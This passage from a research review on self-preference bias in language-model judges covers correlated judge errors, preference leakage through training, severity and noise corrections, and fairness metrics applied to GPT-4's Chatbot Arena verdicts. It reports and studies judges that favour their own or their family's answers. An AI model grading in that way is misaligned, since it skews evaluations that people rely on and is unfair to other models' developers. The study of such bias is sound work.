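effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Two of the nine, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, also sat on the DBG panel. At the same average correlation, a panel of three is worth about 1.7 judges (own calculation).

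Chen, Wang and colleagues say that cost kept them from using stronger panel members, which might have given more reliable verdicts. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they may share more of the mistakes they do make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

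The overlap also depends on which judge is being tested. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. A panel of leading models is therefore likely to miss some of a leading judge's mistakes because it makes the same ones, but to mark a small judge's different mistakes as errors.

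Comparison with human ratings can reveal a bias that all the model judges share, though human ratings are noisy too. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three judges from different companies rate models' behavior on traits such as caution and wordiness. Across the 25 models, the human and judge ratings had an average correlation of 0.51, which was below 1 partly because the people's ratings were inconsistent. But the judges' ratings of wordiness followed word count far more closely (0.87) than people's did (0.44). This shows that judges from different companies can differ from people in the same way, which agreement among the judges would not reveal. Because the ratings measured style rather than quality, they don't show that a panel of judges would pick the wrong answers.

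When a judge scores itself higher than other judges do, the reason can be hard to determine. In K-Bench, Brueckner and colleagues compared the margin by which each judge scored itself above the other models with the margin the other judges gave it, which cancels out differences in severity. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself by 0.83 points and Grok 4.5 by 0.11. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Claude Opus 5, its closest competitor, 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. Without Claude in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol's excess would still be about 0.72 (own calculation), so that low score explains little of it. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second, while the other judges ranked Luna fourth. This could be favouritism toward its own model family or a real difference in how the judges assess quality, and the study has no human scores to show which.

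### Training links between panel and judge

A panel may favour a judge's answers because the judge learned from a panel member's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed how this can happen. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of a small model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the trained copies against one another.

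Their leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher judges with its average win rate across both teachers. The score is the difference divided by that average. A student that gets 62% from its own teacher and 38% from the other averages 50%, so its score is 24%. The published score is the mean of the two students' scores. It was 23.6% for a pair of students built on Mistral-7B, one taught by GPT-4o and the other by Gemini.

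The link between judge and student can be indirect. When the teacher was a model trained on the judge's output, the score was about 19% to 22%. It was 8.9% when teacher and judge were different models from the same series, and 2.8% when they were more distantly related models in the same family. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so recognition probably wasn't why they favoured them. Style was part of the cause. In a later test with a different judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

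The leakage score shares a weakness with the reference gap. It was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama-3.3, which could mean that neither judge favoured its own student. But it would also be close to zero if the two judges had similar preferences and favoured both students equally.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by testing models of different types from those on the panel, but one judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is related to the panel member DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained this judge on answers from its model R1, which it had built on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek-V3 favours this judge's answers, the panel's 49.0% is too high and the judge's gap of 4.8 points is too small.

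Repeating the measurement without the suspect panel member would show how much the result depends on it. Chen, Wang and colleagues dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for their rewriting experiment, because it had done the rewriting. Llama-3.1-70B's gap against Llama-3.1-8B on the original answers then rose from 0.4 to 3.3 points, although the judge's verdicts had not changed. Training links are not the only possible reason, because a panel of two can split evenly, and the panel's win rates moved toward 50% in all four pairings.

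## How can scores be compared when some judges are harsher than others?

When a judge scores answers one at a time, the simplest check is to subtract a human's score from the judge's. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, defined self-bias this way, as the average over a model's own answers of

judge's score − human score.

One study tested six models that are now obsolete. One task was translation from Yoruba into English, scored from −25 (many severe errors) to 0 (no errors). GPT-4 scored its own first attempts 8.1 points higher than a graduate student did, Gemini 9.6 points higher and GPT-3.5 19.6 points higher.

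But a judge that misses errors in all translations will also miss them in its own, so these figures reflect both self-preference and the judge's general severity. Separating the two requires knowing how the judge scores other systems' work. Xu and colleagues had the models score 100 translations by a different system, and GPT-4 and Gemini rated them more harshly than an automatic quality measure did, so general leniency probably doesn't explain the high scores they gave their own translations. Xu and colleagues report no such harshness for GPT-3.5, whose 19.6 points may mostly reflect leniency.

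Judges can differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. None of this 219-point difference can be self-preference, because students wrote the essays. If each judge scored its own essays as leniently or harshly as it scored the students', subtracting human scores would make Llama look biased toward itself and Claude look heavily biased against itself. Correlations with human scores don't reveal this problem, since they were similar for all twelve judges (0.47 to 0.56).

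We can cancel out severity by taking the amount by which a judge overrates its own answers and subtracting the amount by which it overrates everyone else's, much as Brueckner and colleagues did in K-Bench. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) contains a small example, in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged descriptions written by agents built on four models. On one measure, the Gemini judge was simply more lenient. It scored Gemini's descriptions 0.07 higher than the GPT judge did (0.67 against 0.60), but it also scored Claude's 0.09 higher and GPT's 0.10 higher. On a second measure, task accuracy, both judges gave Claude 0.77, while each gave its own family's model 0.05 or 0.06 more than the other judge did. Severity can't produce that pattern, although the differences are small.

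### The regression, term by term

Subtracting twice assumes that the judge's scores rise as fast as the human scores when answers get better. Many judges use a narrower range. Spiliopoulou and colleagues allow for this by fitting a regression, which estimates several influences on a score at once:

judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error.

The terms are as follows:

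- α is a baseline common to all judges, and δ is the judge's severity, which is lower for a harsher judge.
- β is the judge's sensitivity to quality, meaning how far its score rises when the human score rises by one point. A judge with β = 0 ignores quality as people see it.
- γ is the self-preference. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra credit that the judge gives its own answer over an unrelated model's answer with the same human score.
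- λ is the extra credit for answers by other models in the judge's family. Without this term, a judge that favoured its relatives would seem to favour itself less, because the relatives would be part of the comparison group.
- η allows for qualities, such as helpfulness, on which judges in general score higher or lower than people do.

Their example is the simulated judge described earlier, with a slope β of 0.8 and an own-answer boost γ of 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Relative to the human score, it overrates its own answer by 0.15 and underrates the other by 0.10. Subtracting the second error from the first gives 0.15 − (−0.10) = 0.25, the correct boost.

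Subtracting twice works here only because the two answers are equally good. If people rate the judge's own answer at 0.8 and the other at 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.89, which is 0.09 too high, and subtracting twice gives 0.19. If people instead rate the judge's own answer at 0.2 and the other still at 0.5, the result is 0.31 (own calculations). In general, subtracting twice gives γ + (β − 1) × lead, where the lead is how much higher people rate the judge's own answer than the other. The regression estimates β from the data, so it recovers γ = 0.25 in every case.

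Severity would make a single subtraction even more misleading. If this judge were also 0.2 points harsher on everything, it would give its own 0.5 answer a score of 0.45 and appear to mark itself down, despite its boost of 0.25 (own calculation).

### Results for nine models from 2024

Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 596 prompts, some asking questions and some asking for summaries. In November 2024, nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered every prompt, producing 5,364 answers. The same models judged the answers on completeness, conciseness, sound reasoning, correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The mean of the three human ratings served as the reference.

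GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude v2 seemed to favour itself in the raw scores but showed almost no self-preference after the correction. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, most of all on faithfulness, where people saw little difference between the models. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

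These effects were small. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare them to a 0.02 difference between two models' scores, but a gap that small can determine whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher.

The main results held under several changes to the analysis. The estimates barely changed after controlling for answer length or after replacing the straight-line relation between human and judge scores with a curve. They shrank slightly after excluding the two weakest models, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained statistically significant.

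Spiliopoulou and colleagues also replaced the human reference with the average score from one family's judges, such as the Claude models. They applied this reference only to the other families' answers, and repeated the process for each family. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers, and Llama 3 8B still marked its own down, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of the human raters.

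The regression's estimate of self-preference could still depend on style. If a judge values a certain way of writing more than the reference raters do, and its own answers are written that way, the regression will count the difference as self-preference. Length is one such feature and was checked, but other features of style were not controlled for.

### When the reference scores are noisy

Random errors in the reference scores can also create apparent self-preference. The reliability of these scores is the share of their variation that comes from real differences in quality. As reliability falls, human scores predict the judge's scores less well, and the fitted slope shrinks from β to roughly β × reliability. The regression then makes too small an allowance for better answers. If the judge's own answers really are better, part of their lead ends up in the own-answer term:

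false self-preference ≈ β × (1 − reliability) × lead.

A judge with a slope of 0.8 and no self-preference will score its own answers 0.16 higher than other models' answers if they are better by 0.2. If the quality measure has a reliability of 0.6, the regression attributes only 0.096 of that gap to quality and the other 0.064 to self-preference. If the judge's answers are worse by 0.2, it will appear to mark itself down by 0.064 (own calculations).

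A reliability of 0.6 is realistic here. The human raters' alpha averages 0.28, ranging from 0.14 for sound reasoning to 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness. Averaging three raters removes some of the noise. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single rater, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives 3 × 0.28 / (1 + 2 × 0.28), or about 0.54 (own calculation). This is only a rough guide, because alpha can be low for reasons other than noise. In simulated data, *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) found an alpha below zero, mainly because some graders scored everything higher than others did. Removing those differences in severity raised agreement substantially.

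Noise would tend to make strong models look biased toward themselves and weak models look biased against themselves. The results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit this pattern, but the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, fits it less well. With a slope of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.54, a lead of about 0.05 would produce a false self-preference of 0.02 (own calculation). That lead would be large, given how closely the models' mean scores clustered near the top of the scale. Noise may therefore explain part of the measured self-preference but probably not all of it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variation among human raters can inflate their estimates. Changing the reference doesn't rule this out, because other models' scores are noisy too.

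A second, independent human score can show how much of an apparent bias in the judges comes from noise in the human scores. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, the judges appeared to overrate the weakest fifth of essays by 62 points and underrate the strongest fifth by 216. Some of this difference comes from noise, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human scored too low. For English essays with two human raters, Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one rater's score and compared the judges with the other rater. The pattern clearly remained on two of the four sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last.

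### Judging selections instead of prose

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided differences in writing style by giving the judges no text written by a model. They asked ten models to choose 20 story ingredients, 30 times each, from a list of 200 ready-made sentences that each described an event, character, setting or style. The ten models then judged all 300 selections three times, without knowing which model had made each one, on four seven-point scales, including originality and coherence.

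The models' choices were still distinctive. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

The difference between the scores a judge gave its own selections and those it gave other models' selections ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It was +0.86 for GPT-5.5 and −0.67 for Grok 4.3. Much of this variation reflected quality as judged by the other models. For example, nearly all of them also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

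To correct for quality and severity, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression with an own-answer term and separate adjustments for each judge, each model that made selections and each selection. They had no human scores, so they used the judges' combined scores to measure each selection's quality. The own-answer effect was +0.181 points with all ten judges and +0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

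Those two judges barely distinguished between selections. On every scale, each put at least 81% of its ratings on two neighbouring scores. This regression adjusts for a judge's severity but, unlike Spiliopoulou and colleagues', not for its sensitivity to quality. If a judge gives everything a 6 and the other judges rate its own selections one point below average, it will appear to overrate itself by a full point after the adjustments (own calculation). This is the same error as treating a judge that flips coins as biased, and it probably explains why two judges could shift the average so much.

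Dropping judges after seeing their scores is questionable, so Chae and colleagues also kept all ten and let the own-answer effect differ from judge to judge. The average was still +0.181, but its 95% interval widened from [0.13, 0.23] to [−0.08, 0.44]. The individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.41, more than twice the average. Chae and colleagues therefore found no clear tendency shared by all the judges, but some may still have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down. The result is also weak evidence about self-preference in prose, because the study removed the wording that a judge might recognise or like.

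### Telling the judge who made the selection

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges whose work they were scoring, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs of selections. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had given the two similar scores in the first experiment. The judge then scored each selection twice, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled as another language model's. No label named a model, so a model's reputation could not affect the result.

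Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher on average with the "own" label than with the "other" label, regardless of which model had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their earlier scores without labels, six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the "other" label.

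Real authorship had almost no effect (+0.02), but this isn't evidence against self-preference, because Chae and colleagues had matched the pairs on the judge's own scores. If a judge had overrated its own selections in the first experiment, the matching would have paired them with other models' selections that it scored equally high, removing the bias from the comparison.

They repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten to make the styles more alike. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. An authorship label can therefore change a judge's scores, though not always in the judge's favour. Most evaluations don't tell judges who wrote the answers, so the result matters more for self-correction, where the context may identify the work as the model's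 own.

### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge may also favour answers by related models. *Who Judges Matters* tested this with four families of open models from 2024. One judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed its own answers. A family's "support" is its average result, counting a win as 1 and a tie, or a verdict that reversed when the order was swapped, as one half. A judge's severity can't affect support because each comparison always splits one point between two families.

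A judge's support for its own family, minus its average support for the other families, can still reflect the family's quality. A strong family will do well on this measure even with a fair judge. The study instead compared different judges' support for the same family, so that every judge was assessing the same answers. The table shows both measures. The "same judge" figures for Llama and Gemma are this report's calculations from the published support data.

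| Family | Support from its own judge | Mean support from the other judges | Same judge: own family minus other families | Same family: own judge minus other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks fair by the first measure, but they are equally biased by the second, which averages 6.7 points across the four families. The first measure mostly tracked how good the families' answers were, with a correlation of 0.95.

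Like the reference gap, the second measure can make guessing look like bias. A judge that flipped coins would give Yi 50% support, 7.9 points more than the other judges gave it (own calculation). The Yi judge's lift of 7.6 points could therefore come from guessing. Guessing doesn't explain the Qwen result, because coin flips would have given Qwen less support than the other judges did.

The study also checked whether quality explained the preference. On 248 comparisons where two human raters agreed, adjusting for their verdict barely changed the family effect. Familiarity may be a better explanation. Judges gave each word fragment about twice the probability, on average, when the text came from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, because something else about the text could both make it easier to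 predict and make the judge prefer it.

Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compared judges' support for the same family and found differences of +3.8 points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures personality traits in models' answers, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges and used GPT models as a neutral comparison. Switching from the Gemini judge to the Claude judge lowered the Gemini models' trait scores by 0.025 and raised the Claude models' by 0.016. Both changes are in the direction expected from family preference, but they are small.

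Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models check medical answers against lists of criteria. They compared each judge's scores with those from a majority vote of five models, then subtracted the judge's average leniency. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points. They also report family preference among the Gemma judges, which tended to overrate Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model. The two larger Gemma judges overrated it by 3.1 and 4.4 points, but both Llama judges and two of the three Qwen judges overrated it by 3.2 to 4.9, so its scores from the larger Gemma judges are weak evidence of family preference. The smallest Gemma judge provides clearer evidence, because it overrated the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points, while no judge from another family overrated either by more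 than 0.7.

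## What do metrics borrowed from algorithmic fairness measure?

A lender may approve more applicants from one group than from another because it is prejudiced or because that group repays more often. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, who study discrimination in automated decisions, built metrics to separate these explanations, and studies of self-preference have borrowed those metrics. In these studies, the two groups are the judge's own answers and other models' answers, and being the better answer takes the place of repaying the loan.

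### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to it. First, a lender could comply by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, if one group repays more often, a lender that approved exactly the applicants who would repay would break the rule.

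They propose equal opportunity instead. Among applicants who would repay, the lender must approve the same share of each group. If *Y* = 1 means that an applicant would repay, *Ŷ* = 1 that the lender approves the loan, and *A* is the group, the condition is

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = 1).

A perfect predictor always meets this condition. The condition doesn't restrict how the lender treats applicants who would default. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires the lender to approve the same share of future defaulters in each group.

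### From loans to pairs of answers

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) adapts equal opportunity to measure self-preference. Its metric, equal-opportunity bias, is how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer its own answer, minus how often it agrees when they prefer the other answer. The metric is 1 for a judge that always picks its own answer, −1 for a judge that never does, and 0 for a judge that agrees with people equally often in both cases.

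In the four cells introduced earlier, the judge's agreement when its own answer is better is *a* / (*a* + *b*), the justified self-preference rate. Its agreement when the other answer is better is *d* / (*c* + *d*), which is 1 minus the unjustified self-preference rate. Therefore

equal-opportunity bias = justified rate + unjustified rate − 1.

This is the excess of errors in the judge's favour described earlier. Equalized odds adds nothing in this setting because each comparison has only one winner. When the judge wrongly picks its own answer, it makes the same mistake as wrongly rejecting the other model's answer.

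Demographic parity also simplifies, to the judge's self-win rate minus the rate at which it picks the other answer. If there are no ties, this equals 2 × self-win rate − 1, which is the raw self-win rate rescaled so that the neutral point is 0 instead of 50%. It has the same faults as the raw rate.

Wataoka and colleagues prefer equal opportunity because people use model judges in place of human raters, so agreement with human preferences matters most. Demographic parity doesn't require human verdicts, but it assumes that authorship and quality are unrelated. Wataoka and colleagues also report demographic parity, but warn that it can't show that a judge is unfair.

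### GPT-4's verdicts in Chatbot Arena

Wataoka and colleagues took their data from a collection of 33,000 conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses to a question and vote for the better one. They had eight models, all long obsolete, judge each pair of responses in both orders, and averaged each judge's probabilities over the two orders. GPT-4 had the highest equal-opportunity bias, at 0.520. Three of the weaker open models had negative scores, meaning they agreed with people more often when their own answer was the worse one.

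These are the counts for pairs that included one of GPT-4's own answers:

| | GPT-4 picks its own answer | GPT-4 picks the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| **People prefer GPT-4's answer** | 1,852 | 108 |
| **People prefer the other answer** | 160 | 118 |

Several of the metrics described so far can be computed from these 2,238 comparisons. Wataoka and colleagues published the justified rate and the equal-opportunity bias. The other figures are this report's calculations.

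| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-win rate | 2,012 / 2,238 | 89.9% |
| Base rate (people prefer GPT-4's answer) | 1,960 / 2,238 | 87.6% |
| Reference gap | 52 / 2,238 | 2.3 points |
| Justified self-preference rate | 1,852 / 1,960 | 94.5% |
| Unjustified self-preference rate | 160 / 278 | 57.6% |
| Equal-opportunity bias | 0.945 + 0.576 − 1 | 0.52 |
| Demographic parity difference | 2 × 0.899 − 1 | 0.80 |
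| People agree when GPT-4 picks itself | 1,852 / 2,012 | 92.0% |
| People agree when GPT-4 picks the other answer | 118 / 226 | 52.2% |

The published demographic parity difference is 0.749, slightly lower than the 0.80 calculated from these counts. The published figure may include comparisons that people judged to be ties, which the table does not include.

The reference gap shows that GPT-4 favored its own answers only slightly more than people did. Its unjustified rate, however, was above one half, meaning that it chose its own answer in more than half of the comparisons where people preferred the other one. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, since the gap is about three standard errors from zero and the equal-opportunity bias has a standard error of only 0.03 (own calculations). The two measures differ so much because GPT-4 was usually compared with weaker models, and people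 preferred the other answer in only 278 cases.

### How an uneven match raises the score

GPT-4 and the human voters disagreed 268 times, 160 times in GPT-4's favour and 108 times against it. If the disagreements had split evenly, 134 each way, GPT-4 would have picked itself exactly as often as people picked it, and the reference gap would be zero. The equal-opportunity bias would still be 0.41 (own calculation), roughly four fifths of GPT-4's actual score. This is because GPT-4 would have disagreed with the voters in 48.2% of the 278 comparisons they said it lost, but only 6.8% of the 1,960 they said it won.

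The general formula is short. Let *p* be the base rate, and let *e* be the errors in each direction as a share of all comparisons. The justified rate is 1 − *e*/*p* and the unjustified rate is *e*/(1 − *p*), so

equal-opportunity bias = *e*/(1 − *p*) − *e*/*p* = *e*(2*p* − 1) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

With *e* at 6%, this value is 0 at a base rate of 50%, 0.11 at 70% and 0.53 at 90%. It is negative below 50%, and at 10% it is −0.53 (own calculations). A strong model will therefore look biased toward itself and a weak model biased against itself, even though each makes equally many mistakes in both directions.

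The careless judge in the earlier example had the same error rate in both rows, so counting errors within each row gave an equal-opportunity bias of zero, while the reference gap was misleading. The judge here makes the same number of errors in each row, which makes the reference gap zero instead. Both examples are right, so the choice between the metrics depends on which pattern we should expect from a judge that doesn't favour itself.

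A judge with no bias for or against itself can appear to favour itself on one metric and its competitor on another. Suppose that a judge's quality lead over a competing model is normally distributed across questions, and that its answers are better 87.6% of the time. The judge perceives each lead with a random error that has the same spread as the leads, then picks whichever answer looks better, without giving itself a bonus. It will reject its own answer in 14% of the cases where that answer is better and pick it in 33% of the cases where it is worse. The resulting equal-opportunity bias of +0.19 indicates favouritism toward itself. But the judge will pick itself in only 79.3% of all comparisons, and the resulting reference gap of −8.3 points indicates the opposite (own calculations).

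The error rates differ because a model that usually writes the better answer tends to lose narrowly when it loses, and narrow losses are easy to misjudge. Many of its wins are by a wide margin, so they are hard to misjudge.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination depends on whether a decision-maker applies the same threshold to everyone, but an error rate averages over all the cases on one side of that threshold, including the easy ones. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) illustrates the problem with data on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Because the two groups' estimated risks had different distributions, detaining everyone above the same level of risk would produce different false positive rates. A difference in error rates may therefore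 reflect the mix of cases more than the decision-maker's behaviour.

GPT-4's self-win rate was above the base rate, whereas the unbiased noisy judge's falls below it. If the human verdicts were accurate, this would be evidence that GPT-4 favors its own answers, though by less than 0.52 suggests.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

The reference gap, as shown earlier, is unearned credit minus unrecognised merit. Roytburg and colleagues write each part in terms of the judge's error rates, which connects the two kinds of metric:

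reference gap = (1 − *p*) × unjustified rate − *p* × (1 − justified rate).

Using GPT-4's picks where they use probabilities, its unearned credit is 0.124 × 0.576, or 7.1 points, and its unrecognised merit is 0.876 × 0.055, or 4.8 points (own calculation). Subtracting the second from the first gives the 2.3-point gap. The cases where GPT-4 failed to pick its own better answer therefore cancel about two thirds of the credit it wrongly gave itself.

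A judge can therefore lower its reference gap by making more mistakes. If GPT-4 had rejected another 52 of its own better answers, its gap would have been zero. Its unjustified rate would have stayed at 57.6%, and its equal-opportunity bias would have dropped only to 0.49 (own calculation).

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the unjustified rate is the quantity to study, since unrecognised merit only hides it. That rate is the right one for studying what happens to better answers by other models, but it leaves out how often such answers occur. GPT-4's 57.6% applied to one comparison in eight, so judging how far GPT-4's votes moved a ranking requires the 2.3 points.

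### Why the measures cannot all agree

A similar dispute arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity.

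Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together. In any table of four cells, the false positive rate follows from the base rate, the false negative rate and the reliability of a positive verdict. Rewritten for judges, with *v* as the share of the judge's picks of itself that the reference endorses, the equation is

unjustified rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × justified rate.

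For GPT-4 this gives 7.05 × 0.086 × 0.945, or 57.6%. The result is high mainly because of the first factor. If GPT-4 had faced equally good opponents, with the same justified rate and people still agreeing with 92.0% of its choices in its own favor, its unjustified rate would have been 8.2% (own calculations).

In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and that difference was enough to make equal reliability incompatible with equal error rates. The difference between groups can be much larger in a study of self-preference. People preferred GPT-4's answers 87.6% of the time and its opponents' answers the other 12.4%.

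*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for tools that give probabilities. It considers three conditions. In each group, the stated probability must match the share of people given it who reoffend. The average probability given to people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average given to people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The paper also shows that they can hold approximately only if one of those two cases approximately holds.

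The proof for a judge's verdicts is short (own derivation). Error rates are equal when *bd* = *ac*. Verdicts are equally reliable whether the judge picks its own answer or the other one when *ab* = *cd*. If the judge makes errors in both directions and is sometimes right, both equations can hold only when *a* = *d* and *b* = *c*, which makes the base rate 50%. The reference gap is zero when *b* = *c*. Unless the judge makes no errors, this can hold alongside equal error rates only at a base rate of 50%.

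Reliability can even suggest the opposite bias from the error rates. Economists who study police searches use an outcome test, which compares how often searches of different groups find something illegal. If searches of one group succeed less often, the police are presumably searching that group on weaker evidence. People agreed with GPT-4 92.0% of the time when it picked its own answer, but only 52.2% of the time when it picked another model's. By this test, GPT-4 required less evidence to pick another model's answer than to pick its own, which would be a bias against itself.

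That conclusion would be unsafe, because outcome tests also suffer from infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives an example in which police search drivers in one group when the chance of guilt is at least 25%, and drivers in another when it is at least 30%. The lower threshold is harder on the first group, but the outcome test suggests that the police are harder on the second. The paper proposes estimating the thresholds directly instead of inferring them from success rates.

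### The case for conditioning on quality

Despite these problems, separating the comparisons a judge should win from those it should lose has two advantages. A judge that flips coins has an equal-opportunity bias of zero whatever its opponents are like, while its reference gap can be nonzero, depending on the opponents. A perfect judge also has an equal-opportunity bias of zero, but may not score zero on demographic parity.

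Conditioning can also reveal a bias that is hard to see when opponents are weak. The formula given earlier for the expected self-win rate, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also applies to pairwise judges, gives 76% for GPT-4's published rates at a base rate of 50%, which is 26 points too high (own calculation). At that base rate, the reference gap is always half the equal-opportunity bias. GPT-4's rates would probably change against stronger opponents, so the 26 points are not a forecast. Still, a gap of 2.3 points measured against weak models is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would have judged a close rival.

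The strongest argument is about fairness to the opponent. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) observes that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker, while error rates tend to matter more to the people being judged. Someone reading a verdict for GPT-4 can be reassured that 92.0% of such verdicts were correct. But a developer whose model wrote the better answer cares about how often that answer wins, which was 42.4% of the time.

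The two interests can conflict directly. A judge whose answers usually win can agree with people more often by leaning toward itself whenever it is unsure. Signal-detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to the question of when language models should act, shows how much there is to gain. It describes an observer by its sensitivity, or how well it tells two cases apart, and its criterion, or how much evidence it needs before it says yes. If "yes" means "my own answer is better", the formulas are

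sensitivity = *z*(justified rate) − *z*(unjustified rate),

criterion = −½ [*z*(justified rate) + *z*(unjustified rate)],

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A negative criterion means that the judge leans toward itself, and the criterion is zero exactly when the equal-opportunity bias is zero.

GPT-4's sensitivity was 1.41 and its criterion −0.89. The table shows what the same sensitivity would produce with other criteria, at the same base rate (own calculations).

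| Criterion | Agreement with people | Equal-opportunity bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no lean) | 76% | 0 |
| −0.89 (GPT-4) | 88% | 0.52 |
| −1.39 (highest agreement) | 89% | 0.73 |

A judge chosen only for its agreement with people would thus agree with them about one percentage point more often than GPT-4 did, but its equal-opportunity bias would be much higher. Whether that bias is a fault depends on what the judge is for. An author's track record is useful evidence for predicting human votes. But if the judge is meant to assess the answer itself, relying on the track record is what Hardt and colleagues call profiling, and a bias metric should count it.

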